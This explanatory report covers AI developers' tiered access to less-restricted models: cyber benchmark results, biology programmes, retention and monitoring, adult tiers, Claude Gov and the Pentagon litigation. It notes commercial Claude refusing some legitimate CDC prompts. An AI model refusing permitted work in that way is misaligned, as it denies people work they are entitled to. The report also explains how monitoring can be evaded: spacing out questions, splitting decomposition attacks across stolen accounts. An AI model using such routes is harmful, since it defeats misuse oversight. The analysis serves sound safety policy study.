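Anthropic tested the effect of its tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks from the AI security company Irregular. Most older tests give a model isolated tasks. Irregular's paper *CyScenarioBench* argues that these miss the uncertainty of a real campaign and the way each step depends on earlier ones, so the benchmark uses longer scenarios. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten of these challenges, with five attempts at each under each tier's safeguards.

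In trials without access to the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards.

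On this test, the middle tier, Red Team Access, removes essentially all the protection. The model failed 16 trials at this tier because it could not do the task, not because anything stopped it. Someone who moves from the public version to Red Team Access goes from no help with these attacks to about as much as the model can give.

The sample is small. If the trials were independent, seeing no blocks in 50 trials would be consistent with a true block rate of up to about 6%, and seeing 34 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of roughly 54% to 79%. The uncertainty is larger than that because five attempts at the same challenge are not fully independent. The 67.6% figure also can't be a count out of 50 (33 successes would be 66% and 34 would be 68%), so Anthropic must have used a different number of trials or another way of scoring for the comparison. Even a 6% block rate would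 stop few of these attacks, so the results still suggest that Red Team Access keeps little protection against them.

The Defense result is harder to interpret because its apparent 92% block rate counts blocks "at some point", which can come after the model has already given useful help. An attacker who gets through three stages of a five-stage attack may be able to finish it alone or with another model. The blocks under the public safeguards all came at the first prompt, before the model had given any help.

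Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success. The real odds depend on where the four successes came from. If they all came from one challenge that the classifier did not recognise, repetition would work well on that kind of attack and hardly at all on others. Repeated blocks would also give Anthropic grounds to review the account, which is partly why the programme normally requires customers to let the company keep their data.

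Red Team members still face real-time blocks on deploying ransomware, damaging physical systems and testing high-risk safety systems. The Red Team safeguards blocked nothing in the benchmark's 50 trials, so the challenges evidently did not trigger these blocks, and the result cannot show whether they work. Members may also attack only systems they have permission to test, but classifiers can do little to enforce this rule because a request to break into a server usually doesn't show who owns it.

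According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic said the results made it more confident that it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results support the narrower claim that the public safeguards are strict and that the tiers differ roughly as their names suggest. Whether sharing is safe depends on who gets the accounts, which a benchmark of the model cannot measure. The results also don't show how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work.

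Anthropic also ran the test itself, on its own model and safeguards. There is no obvious sign that it skewed the result in its favor, since a company trying to look cautious would be unlikely to publicize a tier with no blocks. An outside tester might still have chosen different attacks, or tried to hide them from the classifier, as a real attacker would.

The result also bears on *k* in the invented example, the harm a malicious user can do with the permissive model relative to the public one. Anthropic's public version completed none of these attacks and its Red Team version completed two thirds, so for multi-stage attacks the gap between default and permissive is about as wide as the model's ability allows. A leaked Red Team account is therefore much more useful to an attacker than a leaked Defense account. The stricter evidence requirements and the limit of 75 users seem justified for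 that reason, but the reliance on attestation seems like a weakness.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 versions gives single answers and no rates, so it does not support a similar estimate for Blue or Red.

### What defenders have found

Anthropic weighs these risks against the many vulnerabilities discovered. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical severity.

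ETV Bharat reports that the partners' number comes from a survey with 33 responses, and that the organisations classified their findings in different ways. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic considers the number an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. An undercount is plausible because only some partners answered. The multiple of five is more doubtful, because the partners with the most to report may also have been the most willing to reply. "Verified" here means that the partners themselves confirmed the flaws, and outsiders generally cannot inspect bugs in a company's private systems.

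Some individual results are easier to check. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The maintainers of both have released patches. Anthropic also reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox result is better evidence than the survey total because the product is named, the vulnerabilities were fixed, and there is an earlier model to compare against.

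Even so, this comparison between a stronger model and a weaker one reveals little about the effect of safeguards, because Glasswing gave its members both a more capable model and looser restrictions. Anthropic says its generally available models can still search for vulnerabilities in a customer's own source code. Some of the 129,000 discoveries might therefore have been possible with an equally capable public model. The permissive tier would then have helped mainly in harder cases, where a defender had to build an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, and the total does not show how many of these there were.

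The most detailed outside check comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck. He follows Anthropic's public ledger of flaws it has found and reported to software maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his count for early November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings on its dashboard, but the ledger listed only 7,349. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. That left 5,276 unique vulnerabilities, of which 217, or about 4%, had a fix.

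Progress had also slowed by this measure. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the ledger showed 27 fixed findings in June. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. Some of the delay may be in record-keeping, since Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had gone months without updating the ledger before filling in the gaps.

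Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, because many entries turned out to be duplicates or were withdrawn. The claim may still be consistent with the ledger, which gives a rate of 94.3% if duplicates count as real flaws found twice and only the 419 withdrawn entries count as errors, though the match could be a coincidence. If Anthropic does count this way, the figure measures how many of the reported flaws are real. It leaves out how many are new, which matters more to the maintainer who has to read the reports.

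Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, got worse results than either figure would imply. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34 of them. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as real but of low severity. One project cannot establish the overall error rate, but Stenberg had no stake in the programme, which is rare among those judging the reports.

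Garrity's count and the survey mostly cover different software, so the count does not refute the survey. The ledger tracks what Anthropic reports to outside maintainers, while the partners were fixing flaws in their own systems, where a repair may never become public. Even on the more generous figure in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, repairs are far behind discoveries, with more than 9,300 patches released so far against a total of about 135,000 flaws.

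OpenAI said in April that its Codex Security tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Counting repairs is more informative than counting discoveries. But Codex Security is a scanning product, not a tier of Trusted Access for Cyber, so the number is not evidence in favor of reducing safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in May that early testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to validate serious flaws, and it promised details later.

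Human review is the bottleneck. In October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings, and launched a free scanner that lets maintainers of critical projects receive and sort the findings themselves. This moves some of the checking from Anthropic's staff to maintainers, who are often volunteers. In return, the company has offered some help, including $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

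Anthropic will also give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes serious flaws, starting with those it reports from January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that the old deadline assumed other people were unlikely to find the same bug, whereas AI models increasingly do. If that is right, privileged access gives defenders only a short head start, and if they leave a flaw unpatched for several months, an attacker's model may have found it too.

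## How do biology, enterprise and adult-user tiers exchange blocking for other controls?

In Anthropic's test of its cybersecurity tiers, Red Team Access blocked nothing, so the main protection against a dishonest member came from vetting, account controls and Anthropic's records. Biology programmes also block less before the model answers and check more before admission or afterwards. Checking is harder in biology because a virus has no owner who can authorise questions about it, whereas a penetration tester can produce a contract that names the systems they may attack.

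### What biologists gain from access

Biologists without special access get the full ability of Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Fable 5, only for fairly elementary questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that queries about life-science research and development still go to the weaker Opus models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from the life-science consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the affected subjects. Paying more does not remove this restriction. Anthropic narrowed the blocks on everyday medical questions in August, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but its help pages still recommended against using Fable for professional biology or drug development.

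With fallback, a scientist who sends the same prompt hundreds of times may get answers from two different models and mistake the difference between them for a finding. Anthropic labels each answer with the model that wrote it, and users can choose to have a blocked conversation pause instead of switching models. But the classifiers also check connected files, search results and the model's memory, so a toxicology paper in a project folder could change which model answers a harmless question. IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to log which model produced each result.

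How much a blocked biologist loses depends on the gap between Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and Opus 5, which they would use instead. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical in the field. Anthropic gave no figure for Opus 5. In a more direct comparison from June, a blind test, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The judges worked for the developer. Opus 5 was also not out yet, so the gap may now be smaller.

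Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1. At the start of September, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to open the programme to more life scientists. Only a set of US organisations could use the model at that time.

In June Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for members. In September it instead described safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities", with all the others still in place. According to Anthropic technical documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs, Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers for the same categories of harm as Fable 5. A member could therefore still be blocked, though presumably less often.

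Anthropic said it restricted biology so broadly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and it worried that well-resourced malicious actors would use them for very risky research. Such actors are harder to vet than a lone amateur because they might own a real laboratory and employ real virologists. Certificates and institutional addresses would do little to expose them, so the checks would have to establish what the laboratory was working on and who was paying for it.

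Exemptions for vetted users predate the 2026 programmes. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, it let some users have models without the new classifiers. It vetted them by hand, checking each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. Good information security helps limit leaks from honest members' accounts. Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked logins.

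Being a genuine scientist is not enough to have the biology blocks removed. In August 2026 Anthropic offered cheaper plans to principal investigators (the scientists who run laboratories) at universities and nonprofit institutions, who could add other researchers in their laboratory once Anthropic had verified them as principal investigators. But Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that those working in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models. This seems sensible, because a principal investigator who adds the wrong person to a discounted plan loses Anthropic some revenue, whereas the same mistake could help someone make a weapon if the plan also removed the biology blocks.

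### OpenAI's separate biology model

OpenAI trained a separate model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, on additional biology data. It outperformed the ordinary GPT-5.5 on useful biological work, often while generating less text. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers tests in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life-science research, and tests of whether the model could help with weapons.

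The model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk in OpenAI's framework, but not the next, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, an internal safety group approved the safeguards and judged that they reduced the risk enough. OpenAI also runs Rosalind Biodefense, which it presents alongside GPT-Rosalind as the first part of a strategy against biological threats. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes working through "trusted partnerships" with governments, public-health institutions, research organisations and life-science companies.

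Anthropic's design depends more on its public classifiers, while OpenAI's depends more on controlling accounts. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so anyone who defeats Fable's classifiers gets the full biological ability without joining a programme. Defeating the safeguards on GPT-5.5 does not give an attacker the abilities of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, because the public model never had the extra training. Wybitul saw this protection in giving each class of user a separate model. A stolen GPT-Rosalind account, however, gives the thief a model that is more capable in biology than OpenAI's public one, whatever safeguards GPT-Rosalind still has.

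### What records can replace

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also covers customers who use its Mythos-class models through other companies' clouds. Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained data or use it for anything except safety. It also logs all staff access to the data and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. It keeps the data to detect new jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards), spot attacks spread over many requests, and find harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake.

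The records matter even where the blocks are at full strength. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) in Fable 5 and found none, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This plan depends on monitoring, because without records an attacker can take as long as they like.

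Records can also expose a decomposition attack, because a reviewer who reads three weeks of questions together may notice that they add up to a method for growing a pathogen. But the records are normally kept for only 30 days, so someone who asks one question every six weeks will never have two on record at once, unless the first was suspicious enough for Anthropic to keep it longer.

Monitoring also can't take back an answer the user already has. If Anthropic cuts off a hacker halfway through a break-in, the hacker may be stuck, because the next step depends on what the last one found. But a biologist who already has a dangerous protocol can keep using it after losing the account. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for blocking when misuse takes many sessions. A lot of laboratory work takes many sessions, because experiments fail and people come back to ask why, but some harmful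 projects may need only one or two crucial answers.

An approved virologist's records will also look alarming much of the time. A reviewer who doesn't know what the virologist is working on can't easily tell a vaccine project from an attempt to make a virus more dangerous. Google DeepMind's proposal to compare queries with a stated purpose addresses this, and it works best when the purpose is narrow. A question about transmission between mammals would stand out if the stated purpose were "stability of one vaccine protein at room temperature", but not if it were "research on influenza".

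### Loosening twice

Some customers can have both fewer blocks and no records. If attackers make *N* harmful requests, blocking stops a share *b* of them, and monitoring catches a share *m* of the rest in time, then *N*(1 − *b*)(1 − *m*) succeed. Weakening both controls therefore increases the number that succeed by more than the sum of the increases from weakening each one alone.

For *b*, at least one published figure exists. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in a benchmark by SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. If monitoring caught half of what got through, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 3 of 100 harmful requests would succeed. About 6 would succeed with blocking alone, 50 with monitoring alone, and all 100 with neither. Dropping the records that monitoring relies on would therefore add about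 3 successes with blocking in place and 50 without it, so records matter most for the customers with the fewest blocks.

Vetting reduces *N*. If it kept out 95 of the 100 attackers, as in the earlier invented example, a permissive tier with monitoring would let through 2 or 3 harmful requests, about as many as the fully protected public model. Without records, the tier would let through 5, and leaked accounts would add more. The real figures are probably worse for the developer, because someone who can get past a classifier or vetting is likely to be better than average at avoiding suspicion afterwards.

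In cybersecurity, Anthropic has allowed this combination of fewer blocks and no records for organisations that already had a retention exemption. It also relaxed the retention rule for the default model. From September 2026, customers eligible for a new system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready. On Amazon's cloud, the exemption covered only a company's internal use and ran until 31 December 2026, according to terms that IntuitionLabs quotes.

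Anthropic gave up the records less than three months after it had called for them, and before the replacement was in place. The risk is smaller than in the cybersecurity programme because Fable's classifiers check each request as it comes in and still work without storing it. The restriction to internal use on Amazon also helps, since a company knows its own employees better than the people who use its customer-service chatbot. But the slow, determined attackers Anthropic hoped to catch through monitoring would be harder to detect among these customers.

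### What customer-held records restore

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves the records to cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers in industries such as banking, healthcare and law. It planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic says the system gives customers the same privacy as zero data retention while still letting Anthropic detect and respond to misuse.

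| Arrangement for Anthropic's models | Blocks | Who holds the records | Who reviews them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable under the standard rule | Full | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic |
| Fable with zero data retention | Full | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fable with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Full | The customer | The customer, by default |
| Verified access under the standard rule | Reduced in the member's field | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic |
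| Cybersecurity access with an existing retention exemption | Reduced | Nobody | Nobody |

Large firms object to retention mostly because the developer holds copies, so letting the firms keep the records themselves answers most of the objection. A bank already keeps detailed records of what its employees do, often because regulators require it. If it keeps these records too, someone can still investigate an incident afterward.

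A customer that reviews its own records may not always have a reason to look for misuse. A company wants to catch someone who has stolen an employee's login, or an employee who is secretly planning an attack, though it may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly and not tell Anthropic. But if the company itself is misusing the model, it holds the evidence against itself, and a front company set up to gain access would pass its own reviews every time. Customer-held records therefore depend on Anthropic having checked the organisation properly at the start, which makes them riskier for small and unfamiliar companies than for a well-known hospital group.

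Splitting the records also makes some patterns harder to see. An attacker with stolen logins at five companies could send each part of a decomposition attack through a different company. Anthropic's staff might connect the parts if they held all five sets of records, but each company's reviewer would see only a few ordinary questions. Automated alerts could partly fix this if they contained enough information for Anthropic to connect the accounts without seeing the conversations, but the more information an alert contains, the weaker the promise of complete privacy becomes.

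Anthropic may also learn less about its classifiers' mistakes, because one purpose of the 30-day records was to find harmless requests that had been blocked. Customers can report such blocks, but a busy engineer may just rephrase the question. The classifiers might then improve more slowly for the professional work that large customers do most.

### Earlier exemptions in the cloud

Cloud companies let customers change both blocking and monitoring before the 2026 programmes existed. Under Microsoft's 2025 terms for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, any customer could adjust how severe violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content had to be before a filter blocked it. Only approved customers who worked directly with a Microsoft account team could get full control, including the option to turn the filters off. Customers could apply separately for an exemption from abuse monitoring, under which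 Microsoft could store prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have staff review suspicious ones. A customer approved for both would have had fewer blocks and no stored conversations for Microsoft's staff to review.

Under Google Cloud's terms at that time, developers could switch off the adjustable filters on Gemini models, but not the filter for child sexual abuse material. Google logged prompts to look for abuse, but it exempted customers who paid by invoice and let others request an exemption. Paying by invoice, like enterprise status, is a weak credential.

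These exemptions have ordinary uses. A firm that moderates social media has to show a model violent and hateful posts, and a hospital may have to discuss self-harm with it. The filters mainly cover offensive or upsetting content, so turning them off is much less dangerous than removing the biology blocks from a Mythos-class model. But people who use a chatbot built on such a service usually can't tell which filters its operator has turned off.

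### Proof of age

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI then delayed the launch to early 2026 to improve its age estimation first. In March 2026 OpenAI postponed it again, saying it had higher-priority work.

A tier for adults would be far larger than any professional programme, so even a low error rate would produce many mistakes. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 5 million of them under 18, and estimates age correctly 95% of the time for both groups. It would let 250,000 children into the adult tier and wrongly exclude 4.75 million adults. The excluded adults could show an ID, but the service would not know which of the users it had admitted were children. The same error rate in a biology programme with 1,000 members would produce far fewer mistakes, but a single one could be much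 more serious.

Age is easier to prove than professional purpose. Nearly all adults can get a document that proves their age, and they will always be adults, so the developer has little reason to repeat the check except to confirm that the same person is still using the account. A biologist's purpose, however, can change with the next project, and the developer can't infer it from a valid biosafety certificate, which only shows that the biologist was trained to handle pathogens.

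For most sexual content, the concern is whether the user is old enough to see it, which a reliable age check can establish. Sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, are unacceptable whatever the user's age, so those blocks have to stay for everyone. In biology and cybersecurity, the concern is that a competent adult might harm other people. No document can rule that out, so those programmes need monitoring that an adult tier mostly doesn't.

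Monitoring would also suit these customers poorly. An engineer may not mind a reviewer reading questions about a software bug, but few people would want a stranger reading their erotic conversations. Even the age check can be intrusive if the developer stores a passport scan alongside an account's history, because a leak would then connect a legal name to someone's sexual interests. A developer can reduce this risk by having another company check the document, confirm only that the user is over 18, and then delete it. This lets adults prove their age without giving the developer their name, which a biologist applying for access to dangerous knowledge can't reasonably expect to do.

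## What do government versions change, and who sets their limits?

Intelligence agencies have even more reason than adult users to keep a developer's staff from reading their conversations, which may contain state secrets. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers who work in classified environments. Anthropic said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at handling intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages that matter to these agencies. It suggested uses ranging from strategic planning to threat assessment.

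Agencies wanted fewer refusals because analysts with security clearances routinely read secret documents for work. A cautious model has grounds to decline when someone pastes such a document into a public chatbot, since that person may well have leaked it.

Anthropic also said that Claude Gov had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but the announcement gave no scores. Claude Gov's results may differ from those of the other models, because a model trained to refuse less should score differently on any test that counts those refusals.

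### All four layers at once

More details about Claude Gov became public in 2026, after Anthropic sued the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). According to the mostly undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, with weaker safeguards than the commercial model has.

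| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Department of War |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Standard | Fewer with classified material |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | Cannot intervene |
| Monitoring | Anthropic can review stored records, unless the customer has an exemption | Software gives prompts a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see |
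| Usage rules | Full Usage Policy | Fewer restrictions, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

The programmes for security teams and biologists mostly loosen one or two layers, whereas Claude Gov loosens all four. After delivering a model to the department, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The two remaining bans are promises in a contract. If an officer broke either one, Anthropic would have no technical way to stop the breach and probably would not find out.

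Some government users had the ordinary model instead. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, but the episode later counted against the company in court. A government version should prevent such refusals.

### Exceptions in the contract

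The contractual exceptions described in Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* change the permitted uses but not the model. One of Anthropic's criteria is whether the agency is willing to keep discussing its use of the model with the company. This willingness matters more when Anthropic cannot see the use directly.

The Department of War's terms allowed more than the published policy suggests. In March 2026 the policy page still banned malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons, but by January the department's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, lists weapons development as another permitted use.

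Anthropic could reply that a lawful military operation is not "malicious", but a ban on designing weapons is harder to reconcile with permission to develop them. The page may describe only Anthropic's ordinary exceptions, in which case it omits broader ones. The public knew that exceptions existed but could not tell how broad they were, which is roughly what one would expect from the hidden-concession argument.

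### OpenAI and the other suppliers

OpenAI opened its existing cybersecurity programme to governments in April 2026. Gold reported for CNN in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that federal, state and local agencies could get versions of OpenAI's models with fewer guardrails if they passed vetting. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wanted help with cyber defence to reach beyond the biggest companies.

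Access of this kind is narrower than Claude Gov. A county's IT staff could use it to look for security flaws in the county's own systems, but it doesn't settle what soldiers or the police may do with a model. Baker was also talking about which customers get access, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over what an approved customer may do with the model.

OpenAI also supplies the Pentagon, and announced a deal around the time the department broke with Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "safety layer" reportedly included in the deal "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Both men had reason to describe Anthropic's competitors this way, since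 Amodei was criticising a rival and Hegseth was bargaining with Anthropic.

Hegseth's 9 January memorandum is better evidence of the terms. It ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Google, xAI and OpenAI would face the same demand as Anthropic whenever they sell to the department. But a supplier could accept the clause and still leave some refusals in the model, so the clause alone doesn't show how much protection each one gave up. Opinion within the companies was also divided, and some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the list of lawyers in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

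### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

The relationship had gone well until then. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced that they would offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow it and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

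According to the Northern District of California, Amodei explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from trying to second-guess the military.

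Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, saying that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Better models could eventually resolve the objection about reliability, but they would make mass surveillance easier.

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises the department's position as being that the department, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. If his account is right, the objection is understandable, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

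Distrust also grew after an Anthropic executive asked one of the department's software suppliers about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael took the question as a challenge to the mission. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

In February, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If the statement was accurate, the two bans would have blocked little that the department planned to do, and the disagreement was mainly about who would decide unclear cases, such as whether searching a million phone records counts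 as mass surveillance. But Parnell said only that the department didn't want such weapons, and a later secretary might want them.

### The ultimatum and the sanctions

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. He also raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

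At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. The next day Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

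### Two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, one for each law. In March, the Northern District of California suspended the sanctions at issue in its case, and in August it ruled for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them publicly, and had not given it a chance to respond first. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

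Lin saw a contradiction between threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential, and calling the company a danger. That contradiction seems weaker than her other evidence, because an army that relies on a product has the most to lose if its supplier is unreliable. Michael's email is harder to explain, because he was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic just after describing it as an unacceptable threat to national security. The government had also changed its account of the danger, first warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then arguing that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

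In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. In September, they upheld the designation two to one.

The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, for the majority, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)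 reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the Act also required malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

The courts also disagreed about motive, though they reviewed largely the same record. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and found no connection to its public advocacy. Lin had found that the government failed to show it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly.

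The majority's reading of "manipulate" may matter most for other developers. The two disputed bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. But the majority relied on refusals trained into the model. Steptoe reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was probably the CDC episode, which involved the commercial model. If so, the commercial model's refusal helped to justify excluding the government version, and having two versions gave Anthropic little protection.

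Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that officials could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. An official would still have to decide that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would work. But the court's majority interpreted ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was involved, so such a decision could be hard to overturn.

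The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. That is true of every seller of AI models, so the argument depends heavily on how the supplier has behaved.

As of November 2026, the California injunction still blocked the wider sanctions, but the department's own exclusion of Anthropic remained in force. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from department work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply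 Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

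### Did the separate version satisfy the customer?

For a while, the department used Claude with the two bans in place. The Northern District of California found that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback on its performance from government customers. Although a more permissive version already existed, the department then asked Anthropic to remove the remaining restrictions.

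In the dispute, the department wanted fewer limits on Claude for itself and its contractors, and did not ask Anthropic to loosen the safeguards for the public. To that extent, the tier worked as developers say tiers do.

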